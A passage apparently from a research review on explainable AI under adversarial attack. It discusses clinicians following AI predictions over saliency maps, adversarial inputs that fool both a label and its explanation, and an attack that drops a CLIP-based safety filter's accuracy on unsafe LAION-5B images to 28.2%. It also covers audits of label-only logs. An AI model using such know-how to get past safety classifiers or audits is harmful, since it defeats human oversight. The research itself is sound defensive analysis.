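Evidence from unaltered scans suggests that an AI's prediction may influence doctors more than its explanation does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised this to 88.5%, but the improvement was not significant. If doctors mostly follow the prediction, a false one could mislead them whether or not the explanation supports it.

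No user study seems to have shown people a feature adversary together with its label and explanation, using either everyday photographs or medical images. It is therefore unknown how often such an explanation would convince a viewer.

### Systems in which nobody sees the input

No one can check every decision a content filter or self-driving car makes before it takes effect. Vadillo and colleagues point out that in such cases the attacker needs only to change the output and can ignore the explanation. Croce and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a public dataset from which software removed about 176 million images, too many for any team to review, because a classifier built on CLIP judged them unsafe. When they attacked this classifier within a bound of 8/255, using only its CLIP encoder, its accuracy on unsafe images fell from 99.6% to 28.2%.

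Explanations become relevant again if someone audits the decisions later. Suppose the system stores the label and a list of concepts for each image but deletes the image to save space or protect privacy. An auditor who reads "dog", "fur" and "snout" has no reason to doubt the entry, even if the image was the altered car. Anyone who saw the photograph would notice the error, but without it the error is harder to find than one in a difficult medical scan that a doctor can still examine. Keeping the image would let the auditor compare it with the explanation or run it through a separately trained network.
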